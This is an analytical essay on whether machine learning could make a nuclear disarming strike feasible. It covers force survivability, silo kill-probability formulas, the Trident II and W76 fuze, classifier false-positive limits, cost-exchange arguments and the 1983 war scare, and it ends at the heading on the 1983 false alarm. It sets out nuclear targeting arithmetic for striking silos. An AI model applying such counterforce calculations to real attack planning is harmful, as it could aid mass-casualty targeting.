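# Machine Learning and Nuclear Advantage: Missile Accuracy, Monitoring and Missile Defence

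## What a disarming strike requires

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. Nine states have such weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, estimates that they held about 9,745 usable warheads in January 2026. The United States and Russia owned 83% of those.

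A threat to retaliate is credible only if the weapons behind it would survive an attack. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. Two states that each have this capability against the other are mutually vulnerable, and for decades some of them have looked for a way to escape that vulnerability. One way is counterforce, which means attacking the opponent's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack that aims to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively. Machine learning, which means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand, is relevant because much of a disarming strike consists of searching, tracking and aiming.

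A state's ability to deter an attack depends on how many of its weapons would survive one, not how many it owns. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) argued this in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in response to a journalist who had written that ten American hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter assumed that each bomber was at a separate site, in a shelter strong enough to survive at the edge of a bomb crater. He still found that each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it, so all ten would almost certainly be destroyed on the ground.

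### Hardening, concealment and numbers

In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press sort the ways of protecting nuclear weapons into hardening, concealment and redundancy (large and varied forces). Each type of force relies on a different mix of the three.

A silo is a reinforced shaft in the ground that holds one missile, and its location is known. The United States has 400 missiles for 450 silos in and around Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and China has 320 silo launchers for its DF-31B missile alone. Silos are protected by their strength and their number, since an attacker has to use at least one warhead on each. Their strength now protects them much less. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about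 a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017, almost entirely because of better accuracy. The missiles could still survive by being launched quickly, and the US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Delivery Systems* (2020) defends silos partly on the ground that no adversary could be confident of destroying all the missiles before they left. Firing them in time would require launch on warning, which means firing in response to signs of an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed.

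A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. It has little protection against a nearby nuclear explosion and survives by moving and hiding. Russia and China both rely on such vehicles, and China has 132 for intercontinental-range missiles. The United States has none because, as the Carnegie Endowment fellow Sam Winter-Levy explained in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Americans would not tolerate nuclear missiles being driven on their roads. But launchers are fixed, poorly protected targets while in garrison, and Govind Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China normally keep them there and send them out only when tension rises.

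Missile submarines depend almost entirely on concealment. The sea hides them from radar and muffles the little noise they make, but a submarine in port has no more protection than any other ship. An enemy that finds a submarine can target many warheads at once, since an American one carries 20 missiles with an average of four or five warheads each. Britain has four missile submarines and no other nuclear weapons of its own, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that the single boat on patrol carries about 40 warheads.

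Bombers survive by being in the air when the attack lands, or by scattering to more airfields than the attacker can cover. Their government can call them back, but keeping them airborne is expensive. In 1956 American bombers flew an average of 31 hours a month, or 4% of the time by Wohlstetter's calculation, and some of those hours were without bombs. According to *Surprise Attack*, a paper that argues for land-based missiles, the United States today does not keep its bombers armed or waiting on the runway, so a surprise attack would destroy them on the ground.

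The Congressional Research Service traces the American combination of silos, submarines and bombers largely to each military service wanting a share of the arsenal. The argument that the types cover for one another came later, but it is a good one, because an attacker has to solve several unrelated problems at once. This redundancy depends on the number of separate targets. The New START treaty, which had capped American and Russian forces, expired on 5 February 2026, and American experts have since debated putting more warheads on existing missiles. Putting three warheads on a silo missile instead of one would triple what a surviving silo could fire, but it would not increase the number of silos an attacker has to hit.

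### The attacker's chain

To keep one weapon from doing damage, the attacker has to find it, reach it before it moves or fires, and destroy it. If any of these steps fails, the attacker can only try to intercept the missile or its warheads in flight. The success rates of the first three steps multiply. Say an attacker finds 70% of an opponent's mobile launchers, strikes 80% of those before they drive off, and destroys 90% of the ones it strikes. It has then destroyed 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%, of the launchers. Destroying 99% of the launchers it strikes would raise the total to only 55%, whereas finding 95% of the launchers would raise it to 68%.

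Retaliation also depends on a chain of steps, all of which must succeed. Wohlstetter listed six: the retaliating force must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air and missile defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. An attacker can therefore try to stop retaliation without destroying the weapons at their launch sites, most obviously by blocking the order to fire. Wohlstetter already worried that submarines and airborne bombers, the hardest weapons to hit, were also the hardest to reach by radio.

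States have taken precautions against losing their leadership. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if the country no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if its leadership died. The weapons themselves remain the attacker's main problem. Winter-Levy thinks interfering with an opponent's command network might buy the attacker some time, but it would need that time to hunt submarines and launchers.

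### Counting the survivors

In a hypothetical example, a state has 400 warheads, with 200 in silos, 80 on mobile launchers (one per launcher) and 120 on submarines at sea. The attacker does very well against the silos, moderately well against the launchers and poorly against the submarines.

| Force | Warheads before the attack | Share destroyed | Warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 200 | 95% | 10 |
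| Mobile launchers | 80 | 50% | 40 |
| Submarines at sea | 120 | 25% | 90 |
| Total | 400 | 65% | 140 |

Suppose the attacker buys a more accurate missile and destroys 99% of the silo warheads. Two survive there instead of ten, and the total drops from 140 to 132. Destroying every silo warhead would still leave 130. Each percentage point gained removes more warheads from the silos (two) than from the submarines (1.2), but the attacker started with only five points left to gain against the silos. Doubling the success rate against the submarines, from 25% to 50%, would remove another 30 warheads. The total depends mostly on the least effective part of the attack, because nearly all the surviving warheads are there.

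If all 140 remaining warheads were fired, missile defence would have to intercept about 99.3% of them (139 in 140) to reduce the average number that arrive to one. If each interception succeeds or fails independently, a defence that good still has a 63% chance of letting at least one warhead through. A 90% chance of stopping them all requires an interception rate above 99.9%.

The table's total of 140 is the most that the surviving weapons could deliver, since some would fail to launch or miss. The table also assumes that the victim launches no silo missiles before the strike lands. If the victim fired half of them on warning, 100 would already be on their way, five of the rest would survive, and the total would be 235. A surprise attack could instead catch the mobile launchers in their garrisons. If it destroyed 95% of them, only four would survive, and the total would be 104, of which 90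 are on submarines.

An average success rate is most misleading for submarine forces. Suppose the 120 warheads are on three submarines with 40 each, and the attacker has a 25% chance of destroying each submarine. The average loss is 30 warheads, but the actual loss can only be 0, 40, 80 or 120. If the chances are independent, the attacker has a 1 in 64 chance, under 2%, of destroying all three. If the 25% is instead the chance that a new detection method exposes every submarine, and otherwise it exposes none, the average loss is the same but the chance of losing the whole force is one in four. A government that fears a technical breakthrough is worried about this second case, which can't be distinguished from the first by the average alone.

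How many surviving weapons an attacker would tolerate is a political question. Pimpale suggests that a state already at war, or an authoritarian one, might accept the loss of a city or two. Most of the literature assumes that leaders would want to be far more certain of avoiding retaliation.

### Machine learning and the problem of rare targets

The classifier is the most important machine-learning system for finding weapons. To build one for mobile launchers, engineers collect many satellite pictures, label those that contain a launcher, and have a computer adjust the classifier's internal numbers until its output matches the labels as often as possible. The classifier then gives each new picture a score, and its operators choose the score above which they will treat a picture as a detection. Examples of launchers are easy to find because, as Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, China parades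 its launchers through Beijing.

The same method works on signals such as underwater sound. It can also fuse sensors, combining several kinds of reading into one estimate. For a submarine, the readings might come from sonar, from a device that measures small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, and from synthetic-aperture radar, which makes images from aircraft or satellites at night and through cloud. Other machine-learning programs control machines, such as an underwater drone with no radio link to its base, and others help engineers write code and design parts.

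Two numbers describe how good a classifier is. The detection rate is the share of real targets that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of everything else that it flags by mistake, each such mistake being a false positive: a detection reported where the object sought is absent. Operators can trade one against the other by moving the threshold. Neither number, however, answers the question a commander would ask, which is how likely it is that a particular detection is real. For that one needs Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, which also takes in how common the target was to begin with:

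probability that a detection is real = true detections ÷ (true detections + false positives)

Suppose the 80 launchers from the example are among 100,000 vehicle-sized objects in satellite images, and a classifier has a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It would flag 76 of the launchers, along with 999 of the other 99,920 objects, such as lorries, buses and sheds. This greatly narrows the search, from 100,000 candidates to 1,075, but only about 7% of those are launchers.

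When targets are rare, false positives nearly always outnumber real finds. In a disarming strike, the attacker can use a warhead on each false positive, but 1,075 warheads is more than half of the roughly 1,770 that the United States has deployed. Looking again instead takes time, during which the real launchers keep moving. Raising the detection threshold would reduce the false positives, but the attacker would then miss more launchers, which could fire back.

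A second sensor removes most of the false positives if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it has the same two rates and only objects that both sensors flag are counted, 72 launchers remain and the false positives fall from 999 to about ten. Now 88% of the detections are real, but the search misses eight launchers instead of four. This is the mathematical case for fusing sensors, but it also gives the defender a reason to use decoys. If the defender deploys 400 dummy launchers that look right to both sensors, about 361 of them pass both tests and the share of real detections falls to 16%. Missile defence has the same difficulty with the roles reversed, since the defender has to tell real warheads from decoys and debris, a task known as discrimination.

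### Two routes for AI

Artificial intelligence might improve an attacker's chances by improving the software in existing systems, or by making the research and production of new systems faster and cheaper. People who argue about AI and deterrence often consider only one of these.

A state can run better software on the satellites, sonars, radars and missiles it already has. Winter-Levy writes that the United States probably collects more data on mobile launchers than its analysts can go through, and a classifier helps with exactly this problem. Such an improvement can spread quickly, and rivals cannot photograph it. But software is limited by the information in the data. If the satellite was on the other side of the Earth when the launcher moved, no program will recover the movement. There is little public evidence of what states have done so far. Kristensen and Korda report that machine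 learning already contributes to many nuclear command systems, and that outside observers assume it mostly does support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, rather than targeting or launch decisions.

Cheaper research and production would let a state have more satellites, drones and interceptors. Pimpale (2026) makes the fullest case for this in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that states have been unable to meet the requirements of a disarming strike more because of cost than because of physical limits. The argument centres on the cost-exchange ratio, meaning what one side must spend to cancel a weapon the other side adds. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defence runs out of money first. If AI brings the interceptor down to $100,000 while the missile's cost stays the same, the advantage passes to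 the defence. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s.

The evidence for a tenfold cut in costs is weaker than the argument for it. Pimpale examines the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending and sales and administration another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on making and delivering the product. If AI made research, sales and administration free, these companies' costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. To reach a tenth, the cost of making and delivering the product would also have to fall by 70% to 80%. Pimpale argues that bought-in parts contain a lot of hidden engineering labour. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to measure its own orientation, can sell for over $100,000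 and may contain a few thousand dollars' worth of components. But the star tracker is a favourable example, because propellant and test stands involve less engineering labour that AI could replace.

The time a programme takes has a similar lower limit. In the longer version of the argument, Pimpale concedes that beyond some point the speed of physical experiments would limit a programme, however capable the AI. If flight tests and other experiments take up a third of a programme's schedule and cannot go any faster, even instantaneous design work would make the programme only three times as fast.

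Pimpale nevertheless estimates that a state with a large enough lead in AI could go from there to a working disarming capability in two to five years. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who took part in the same interview, doubt that rivals would do nothing in those years. Pimpale answers that the lagging state might pay more for each new silo than the leader pays to defeat it. That may be true of silos, but it is much less obvious for the netting over roads and the dummy vehicles that Lalwani has in mind, which are cheap to make without AI.

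## Missile accuracy: the Trident II and its fuze

An attacker already knows where an opponent's silos are, so whether a warhead destroys one depends on how close it explodes, how powerful it is and whether the missile works. For most of the Cold War, the missiles on American submarines could destroy a city, where a miss of a few hundred metres makes little difference, but they were usually too inaccurate to destroy a silo. The Trident II, which American submarines have carried since 1990, can destroy both.

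The United States debated this capability long before building it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Counterforce Issues for the U.S. Strategic Nuclear Forces* (1978) estimated that 768 Trident II missiles and 12 extra submarines would cost $28.7 billion. Supporters wanted missiles that could survive a Soviet attack and then destroy the silo-based missiles the Soviet Union had held back. Critics replied that Soviet leaders might not be able to tell such a force from one built to strike first.

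### Why submarine missiles used to miss

A ballistic missile can steer only in the first minutes of its flight. It then releases its warheads, which fall towards their targets with no engine or guidance, so a small error in speed or direction at release grows into a large miss thousands of kilometres away.

During those first minutes the missile relies on inertial guidance. Onboard instruments measure each change in its motion, and a computer adds these changes to the starting position to work out where the missile is. Any error in the starting position therefore carries through to the result. Surveyors can measure a silo's fixed position precisely, but a submarine's crew knows its position less exactly after weeks underwater. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, gave this as one reason the submarine missiles of the time could not threaten silos.

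*The New Era of Nuclear Arsenal Vulnerability* (Lieber and Press, 2018) describes how submarine missiles eventually became more accurate than land-based ones. Satellite positioning and similar methods let submarines determine their position precisely before launch. The missiles also got better instruments and began to check their course against the stars, a combination called stellar-inertial guidance. A sensor on the missile sights a star whose direction astronomers know exactly. If the star appears slightly out of place, the computer's estimate of the missile's position or orientation must be wrong, and the missile can correct its course before the warheads separate.

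### Circular error probable

Analysts measure accuracy by the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half the warheads should land. *How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) gives the Trident II a CEP of roughly 100 metres. The lethal radius, the greatest distance at which the explosion would still destroy the target, depends on both the warhead and the silo.

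These two distances give the single-shot kill probability, the chance that one arriving warhead destroys its target. Snyder (2024), in *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, sets out the formula that analysts have used for decades:

kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

When the two distances are equal, the exponent is 1 and the answer is 50%, which matches the definition of CEP. The last column of the table below assumes that one missile in ten fails before its warhead arrives.

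| Lethal radius ÷ CEP | Kill probability | Kill probability with 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% |
| 4 | over 99.9% | 90% |

Halving the CEP raises the kill probability from 50% to 94%, and halving it again brings the probability to almost 100%. If 10% of the missiles fail, the overall kill probability cannot exceed 90%, however accurate the missiles are.

Improving accuracy also raises the kill probability far more effectively than increasing explosive power. The lethal radius grows with the cube root of the yield (the energy of the explosion), so doubling the radius takes a warhead eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP has the same effect on the kill probability as doubling the radius.

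### From 9% to 90%

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the full article behind the Belfer Center brief, Lieber and Press (2017) give the same 9% for a submarine warhead in 1985, but 80% for 2017 instead of the brief's 90%. The difference appears to come from their assumptions about reliability. They use the traditional figure of 80% for their main comparison, but say that modern missiles are probably more than 90% reliable. On either assumption, almost every warhead that arrives lands close enough to destroy the silo.

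The two figures also assume different warheads. The 1985 figure is for an older missile, the Trident I, carrying the W76, with a yield of 100 kilotons (100,000 tons of TNT). The 2017 figure is for a Trident II carrying the 455-kiloton W88. By the cube-root rule, putting the larger warhead on the 1985 missile would have raised its chances from 9% to about 22%. Accuracy therefore accounts for most, but not all, of the improvement. The Minuteman III, the American silo missile, is a cleaner test of accuracy because Lieber and Press give it the same warhead in both years. Its chances rose from 54% to 74% through better guidance alone.

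Lieber and Press apply these figures to a hypothetical force of 200 silos. An attack with 1985 Minuteman missiles, using two warheads per silo, would have left 42 silos intact. A modern attack could destroy all 200 if the attacker also compensated for missiles that fail. One way is to reassign a failed missile's targets to a spare missile within minutes, which American submarines have been able to do since the early 2000s. Lieber and Press do not know whether American war plans use this ability.

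### What the fuze does

A fuze is the device that sets off the warhead. The W76's original fuze set off the warhead at a fixed height, so a warhead travelling slightly too far would pass over the silo and explode beyond it. The new fuze measures how far the warhead has strayed from its intended path and adjusts the moment of detonation, so that many warheads that would have overshot explode above the silo instead. It corrects only the part of the miss that lies along the direction of flight, not any error to the side.

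The Navy had first ordered such a fuze for the W88 in the early 1980s. But it had only about 400 W88s, and START II, a 1990s arms treaty, would have retired the Peacekeeper, the Air Force's best missile against silos. The much more numerous W76 therefore got a version of the same fuze. The Navy received the first W76 with this fuze in February 2009, and by the end of 2016 the United States had made about 1,200 of a planned 1,600. The government presented the work to the public as a way of keeping old warheads safe and reliable. But Rear Admiral George Nanos, who ran the Navy's missile programme, had written publicly in 1997 that changing the fuze alone would bring "a significant improvement".

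Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the new fuze raises a W76 warhead's chance of destroying one of the hardest Russian silos from roughly 50% to 86%. The old figure is roughly 50% because the warhead's lethal radius against such a silo is about the same as the Trident II's CEP. Three warheads with the old fuze would have had an 87.5% chance of destroying the silo (1 − 0.5³), about the same as one with the new fuze, which is why they write that the fuze tripled the killing power of the force. In the formula, 86% corresponds to a ratio of lethal radius to CEP of about 1.7, so the fuze has done as much as a 40% cut in the CEP, without any change to the missile. Against most other hardened targets, which are weaker, the chance rises from 83% to 99%.

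Russia had 136 missile silos at the time. Two warheads on each would take 272 warheads, about 54% of the W76s then on American submarines. Each silo would have a 14% chance of surviving one warhead and a 2% chance (0.14 × 0.14) of surviving both, so about three would be left. If each warhead works only 90% of the time, its chance of destroying the silo falls to 77%, and about seven would be left. Seven missiles could still carry many warheads, since some of the silos held the SS-18, and Bunn and Tsipis list one version of it with ten.

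### Untested conditions

These figures are averages for a kind of attack nobody has ever carried out. Bunn and Tsipis asked how much worse than average the result could be. They considered an attack on American Minuteman silos by Soviet SS-19 missiles, with a CEP of 250 metres and a lethal radius of about 300 metres. The formula gives a 63% chance of destroying a silo with one warhead and 86% with two. If a quarter of the missiles fail, the figure for two drops to 72%, which was close to the official American estimate. They then made each assumption a little less favourable to the attacker.

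| Change in assumptions | Silos destroyed |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| CEP 10% larger | 66% |
| Reliability 10% lower | 67% |
| Warheads 25% less effective | 66% |
| Silos 20% harder | 68% |
| First explosions damage or deflect later warheads | 65% |
| All of these together | 45% |

They had good reasons for each change. A new American missile got 25 to 30 flight tests, then five to ten a year. Its dummy warheads came down at Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll with some of the calmest weather in the world. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 kilometres, whereas many wartime flights would have covered nearly 10,000. Nobody had ever exposed a silo to a nuclear explosion, so estimates of its strength came from calculations and tests on scale models. The first three tests of a new American warhead had produced much less explosive power than its designers predicted.

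That last example also shows why a large attack does not average out all of its errors. If errors differ at random from one warhead to the next, the overall result of firing 2,000 warheads will be close to the expected one. But a design fault, a wrong figure for gravity along the route, or a map that places a whole field of silos slightly too far south affects all the warheads in the same way, so firing more of them does not cancel out the error. The attacker learns the effect of such an error only after firing.

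Some of this is now out of date, because overestimating a missile's accuracy matters little when the missile is very accurate. If the CEP was 10% larger than estimated, a single SS-19 warhead's chance of destroying its target fell from 63% to 56%. When the lethal radius is three times the estimated CEP, the same error lowers the chance only from 99.8% to 99.4%.

By contrast, if the reliability of the warheads aimed at the 136 Russian silos were 70% instead of 90%, about 22 silos would survive instead of seven. Switching to spare missiles would help only with failures the crew could see, such as a rocket that shuts down early, and not with faults in the warheads. A shared error in position could also matter more now than it did in 1983. Bunn and Tsipis could ignore an error of up to 100 metres because the lethal radius was three times that distance. For a W76 attacking the hardest silos, the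 lethal radius is only about 100 metres, and the fuze cannot correct a mapping error.

Earlier estimates have often been too confident. In 1976 Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first American-Soviet arms agreement, used formulas like the one above to argue that Soviet missiles would soon threaten American silos. Other analysts soon found that he had left out important factors, and the Soviet missiles later proved less capable than he had assumed. The Congressional Budget Office was more careful, calculating that accurate Soviet missiles might destroy over 90% of American silo missiles, leaving 100, but that there was a 5% chance they would destroy only 75% and leave 250.

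Leitenberg (1985), in *United States Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities*, surveyed more than 40 models of such attacks and concluded that most published figures for American losses were probably "very exaggerated". The University of Maryland posted the study in 2026, but it predates the Trident II. Leitenberg's doubts about accuracy carry less weight today than his doubts about reliability, shared errors and whether the silos would still hold missiles when the warheads arrived.

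Lieber and Press accept much of this. They call their results the output of a model, and say that a real attack would also depend on intelligence about the targets, the skill of the attacking forces and whether the victim launched on warning. They are more interested in the trend, for which the evidence is strong.

### How much silos matter

The best-known critics, Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas, object in the exchange *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press offer no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines are vulnerable. This objection does not affect the estimates for silos. It has recent support in *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'*, where Sanchez (2026) expects no serious threat to missile submarines in the coming decades.

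In a 2018 letter, Rachel Carr and Thomas MacDonald, scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the claims about accuracy credible but of limited strategic importance, because only the United States and Russia kept many of their weapons in silos. Lieber and Press replied that many countries also have hardened shelters for aircraft and mobile missiles, bunkers for warheads and protected command sites, all of which an accurate warhead can destroy.

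China's silo-building has since weakened the first half of Carr and MacDonald's argument. The second half is that submarines, mobile launchers and bombers could still retaliate, and greater accuracy has done little to change that.

### Silos and conventional missiles

In the same letter, Carr and MacDonald called the claims about conventional weapons too broad and unsupported to take at face value. Lieber and Press themselves had been cautious on this point, writing in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that a conventional weapon has to hit a hardened target directly, whereas for a nuclear weapon "close is good enough".

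Snyder has since done the calculation for two American cruise missiles, the Tomahawk and the JASSM, against American, Russian and Chinese silos. The single-shot kill probabilities are typically well above 90%, comparable to those of American nuclear missiles, and the missile does not need to hit the silo. If that is right, a state could attack silos without nuclear weapons, using missiles that many countries own. Japan, Australia, Poland, Finland and the Netherlands are among those that have bought one or both types. Russia has argued since 2011 that any future nuclear treaty should cover such American weapons, and Snyder's result makes that demand easier to understand.

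The result applies only to missiles that reach the silo. Cruise missiles of this kind fly slower than sound, which gives air defences a chance to shoot them down and gives the silo's owner time to launch. In 1978 the Congressional Budget Office suggested accurate cruise missiles for retaliation because they would take hours to arrive and would probably not look like first-strike weapons. They are more suitable for a first strike if an attacker can fire them from a neighbouring country or from ships nearby, or if the victim's leaders hesitate to answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons.

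### Where machine learning comes in

In public accounts, the W88's fuze compares a measurement with an expected value and adjusts the timing by a rule that engineers wrote in advance. The largest improvement to American submarine warheads this century therefore came from a radar and a simple calculation. The fuze was not trained on examples, so it is not machine learning. Kristensen and colleagues quote a description of it as an "early and sophisticated use of artificial intelligence in a weapon", but few people would call it that today.

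Machine learning can help more with weapons that steer all the way to the target, such as cruise missiles and guided bombs. Many of them use satellite positioning, which an enemy can jam. One alternative is image matching, where the weapon compares a camera or radar picture of the ground with a stored one to work out its position. Snow, smoke or new buildings can spoil the match for a program with fixed rules. A program trained on pictures of the same places in many conditions should be more reliable. Machine learning can also help combine readings from several imperfect instruments when there is no satellite signal.

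For American cruise missiles, this would mostly preserve accuracy rather than increase it. Snyder reports that their CEP is already under three metres and does not expect it to shrink much further. These methods would help the Trident II even less. It steers by its own instruments and the stars, so there is no satellite signal to jam, and its warheads cannot steer after they separate.

The remaining option is simulation. Because flight tests are few, designers rely on computer models of the rocket, the Earth's gravity and the warhead's passage through the atmosphere. Machine learning can make these models faster and fit them more closely to test records, and it might reveal a shared error that engineers had missed. But if the records come from a few dozen flights that ended in calm weather over a lagoon, they contain little information about how a warhead would fly through a snowstorm over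 Siberia, and fitting the models more closely to those records will not add any.

A trained program may also give no sign that conditions differ from those in its training data. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. When testers gave it data on several missiles viewed from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. The program recognised missiles and did not predict their flight, but a simulation of an untested attack could fail in the same way, making planners more confident in the attack without better evidence that it would work.

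### What is left to gain

If two W76s with 90% reliability were aimed at each of the 136 Russian silos, about seven silos would survive. With perfect accuracy and the same reliability, one or two would. On paper, the attacker could get nearly the same result by adding a third warhead for each silo, though interference between the explosions would make it less useful in practice. That would take 408 warheads in total, and the United States had 506 of them on its submarines in 2017. Against Russia's silos, then, machine learning could at most reduce the number of warheads needed by improving accuracy.

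Those savings matter more when there are more silos to attack. China's 320 silos and Russia's 136 make 456, and attacking each with two warheads would take 912, slightly more than all the warheads Kristensen and colleagues counted on American submarines. A state can create this problem for its opponent by building more silos, which requires no advanced technology.

A state with less accurate missiles has more to gain from better accuracy. If its CEP equals the lethal radius, halving the CEP would raise the kill probability by 44 percentage points. Lieber and Press think that any country able to build modern multistage missiles could also build the improved fuze. But such a country would mostly be catching up with methods that the United States developed without machine learning between the 1980s and the 2000s.

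### Smaller warheads

A state can also use better accuracy to lower the yield of its warheads. A warhead with an eighth of the yield has half the lethal radius, so halving the CEP restores the original kill probability. Lower-yield warheads cause less destruction around the target, and if they are accurate enough, they can explode high enough to draw up little soil and still destroy it, which greatly reduces fallout.

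Lieber and Press modelled two attacks on five imaginary hardened sites in North Korea. In the first, ten W88 warheads destroyed the sites and killed millions of people across the peninsula. In the second, twenty guided bombs, each with less than a thousandth of the W88's yield, also destroyed the sites, and the death toll was comparable to that of a conventional campaign as long as the sites were outside cities. They advise scepticism about the precise numbers because fallout depends on the wind, but they think the difference in death tolls would hold for any wind direction.

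They argue that the fear of retaliation and the number of civilians who would die both restrain a leader considering a disarming strike. Accuracy weakens the second restraint. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, agrees that fewer deaths would make a first strike more attractive, especially in a crisis, but finds some reassurance in history. Stronger powers have considered attacking small nuclear arsenals several times, strongly preferring conventional weapons, and no such crisis has ended in a disarming strike. Ludvik credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography, none of which depends on missile accuracy.

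The United States announced in February 2020 that its submarines had a low-yield warhead, the W76-2. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Strengthening Deterrence and Reducing Nuclear Risks*, the warhead is a response to Russia's large stock of shorter-range nuclear weapons, which Russia might use to coerce opponents in a limited war. It was not justified as a weapon for a disarming strike, and it is less effective against silos than a larger warhead on the same missile, because its lethal radius is smaller and the CEP is the same. However, a Russian radar operator could not tell from the missile's flight which warhead it carried.

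Lower casualties would probably matter little to an American president considering an attack on Russia, because Russia's surviving submarines and mobile launchers could retaliate however few people the first strike had killed. Lower casualties could matter more in an attack on North Korea. Its arsenal is small enough that a president might hope to destroy all of it, and the fallout would also reach people in South Korea, an American ally.

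## Short flight times and launch warning: from 1983 to hypersonic gliders

Launching missiles on warning of an attack can cancel much of the advantage of accuracy, because destroying an empty silo achieves little. But the defender has to detect the attack, believe the warning and send a launch order before the warheads arrive. Missiles based closer to their targets leave less time for this. In 1983 the Soviet Union expected to face such missiles soon, and its warning satellites gave a false alarm of an American attack.

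### Detecting a launch

Satellites can detect the infrared light from a large rocket motor from tens of thousands of kilometres away. A satellite can report a launch within a minute or two, but it usually loses the missile when the motor burns out a few minutes later. Ground radar then has to find the missile or its warheads and measure their path to estimate where they will land. Radar cannot detect objects below the horizon, so it picks up a distant missile late in its flight. Most warning systems use both satellites and radar, because the same event is unlikely to cause a false reading in both at once.

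The table compares a missile fired from another continent with one fired from a submarine offshore. The satellite times are for Chinese satellites and come from the Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of US Military Strength* (2026). The other times are round figures for an ordinary ballistic flight towards a radar near the target.

| Minutes after launch | Land-based missile, 10,000 km away | Submarine missile, 2,000 km away |
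|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Alert reaches the command centre | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Radar detects the missile | about 20 | about 4 |
| Warhead lands | about 30 | about 12 |

Suppose sending an order and getting the missiles out of their silos takes five minutes. Leaders facing the distant missile then have about 21 minutes to decide whether to launch if they rely on the satellites, or about five if they wait for the radar. For the submarine missile, they have about three minutes either way. Radars closer to the attacker would confirm the distant launch earlier, which is why countries build them near their borders or on allied territory.

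### The Pershing II and the RYaN computer

NATO planned to start basing a new American missile, the Pershing II, in West Germany at the end of 1983. The commander of Soviet missile defences, Yuri Votintsev, later called the new American weapons in Europe a "cocked pistol to Moscow's temple". The Strategist's article *America's greatest intelligence failure?* gives a flight time to Moscow of five to six minutes, which is almost certainly too short. The missile's official range was about 1,800 kilometres, and an ordinary ballistic flight of that length takes about 11 minutes. Moscow was about 2,000 kilometres from the West German bases, beyond the missile's official range, although Soviet officials claimed that the missile could reach it. Even an 11-minute flight would have been much shorter than the half hour that a missile from the United States needed.

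Soviet intelligence had meanwhile begun looking for signs that would reveal a planned attack well before any launch. The programme was called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", and the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran it with its allies. Agents were to watch for signs such as unusually full car parks at government offices, large blood drives, museums moving their collections and farmers slaughtering livestock in large numbers, according to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020) by the historian Simon Miles.

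A computer was to combine the reports. The best-known description comes from a secret study that the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board finished in 1990. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the study after a 12-year effort to have it released. According to the board, the model used 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, and it put Soviet power at 45% of American power by 1984. That number measured the balance of power, not the chance of an attack, though a Soviet leader who believed his country was falling behind might have expected the United States to exploit its lead.

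Like a modern classifier, RYaN turned many weak signals into one assessment. But people had to choose its weights, because there had been no Western nuclear attacks to fit them to. The reports were also biased. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that KGB posts abroad had to pass on alarming information even when they did not believe it.

Historians disagree about how much RYaN mattered. The board considered it a major influence on Soviet leaders. Miles, using East German and other Eastern European archives, finds that RYaN was still a research project in 1983. Officials did not settle the list of 292 indicators until 1986, and the head of KGB foreign intelligence told East German colleagues in October 1983 that the central decisions were still to come. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign spies, thought RYaN was a waste of time. The 292 indicators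 and the 40,000 factors may belong to different parts of the project, but Miles's evidence makes it unlikely that the computer was guiding Soviet policy that autumn.

### The false alarm of 26 September

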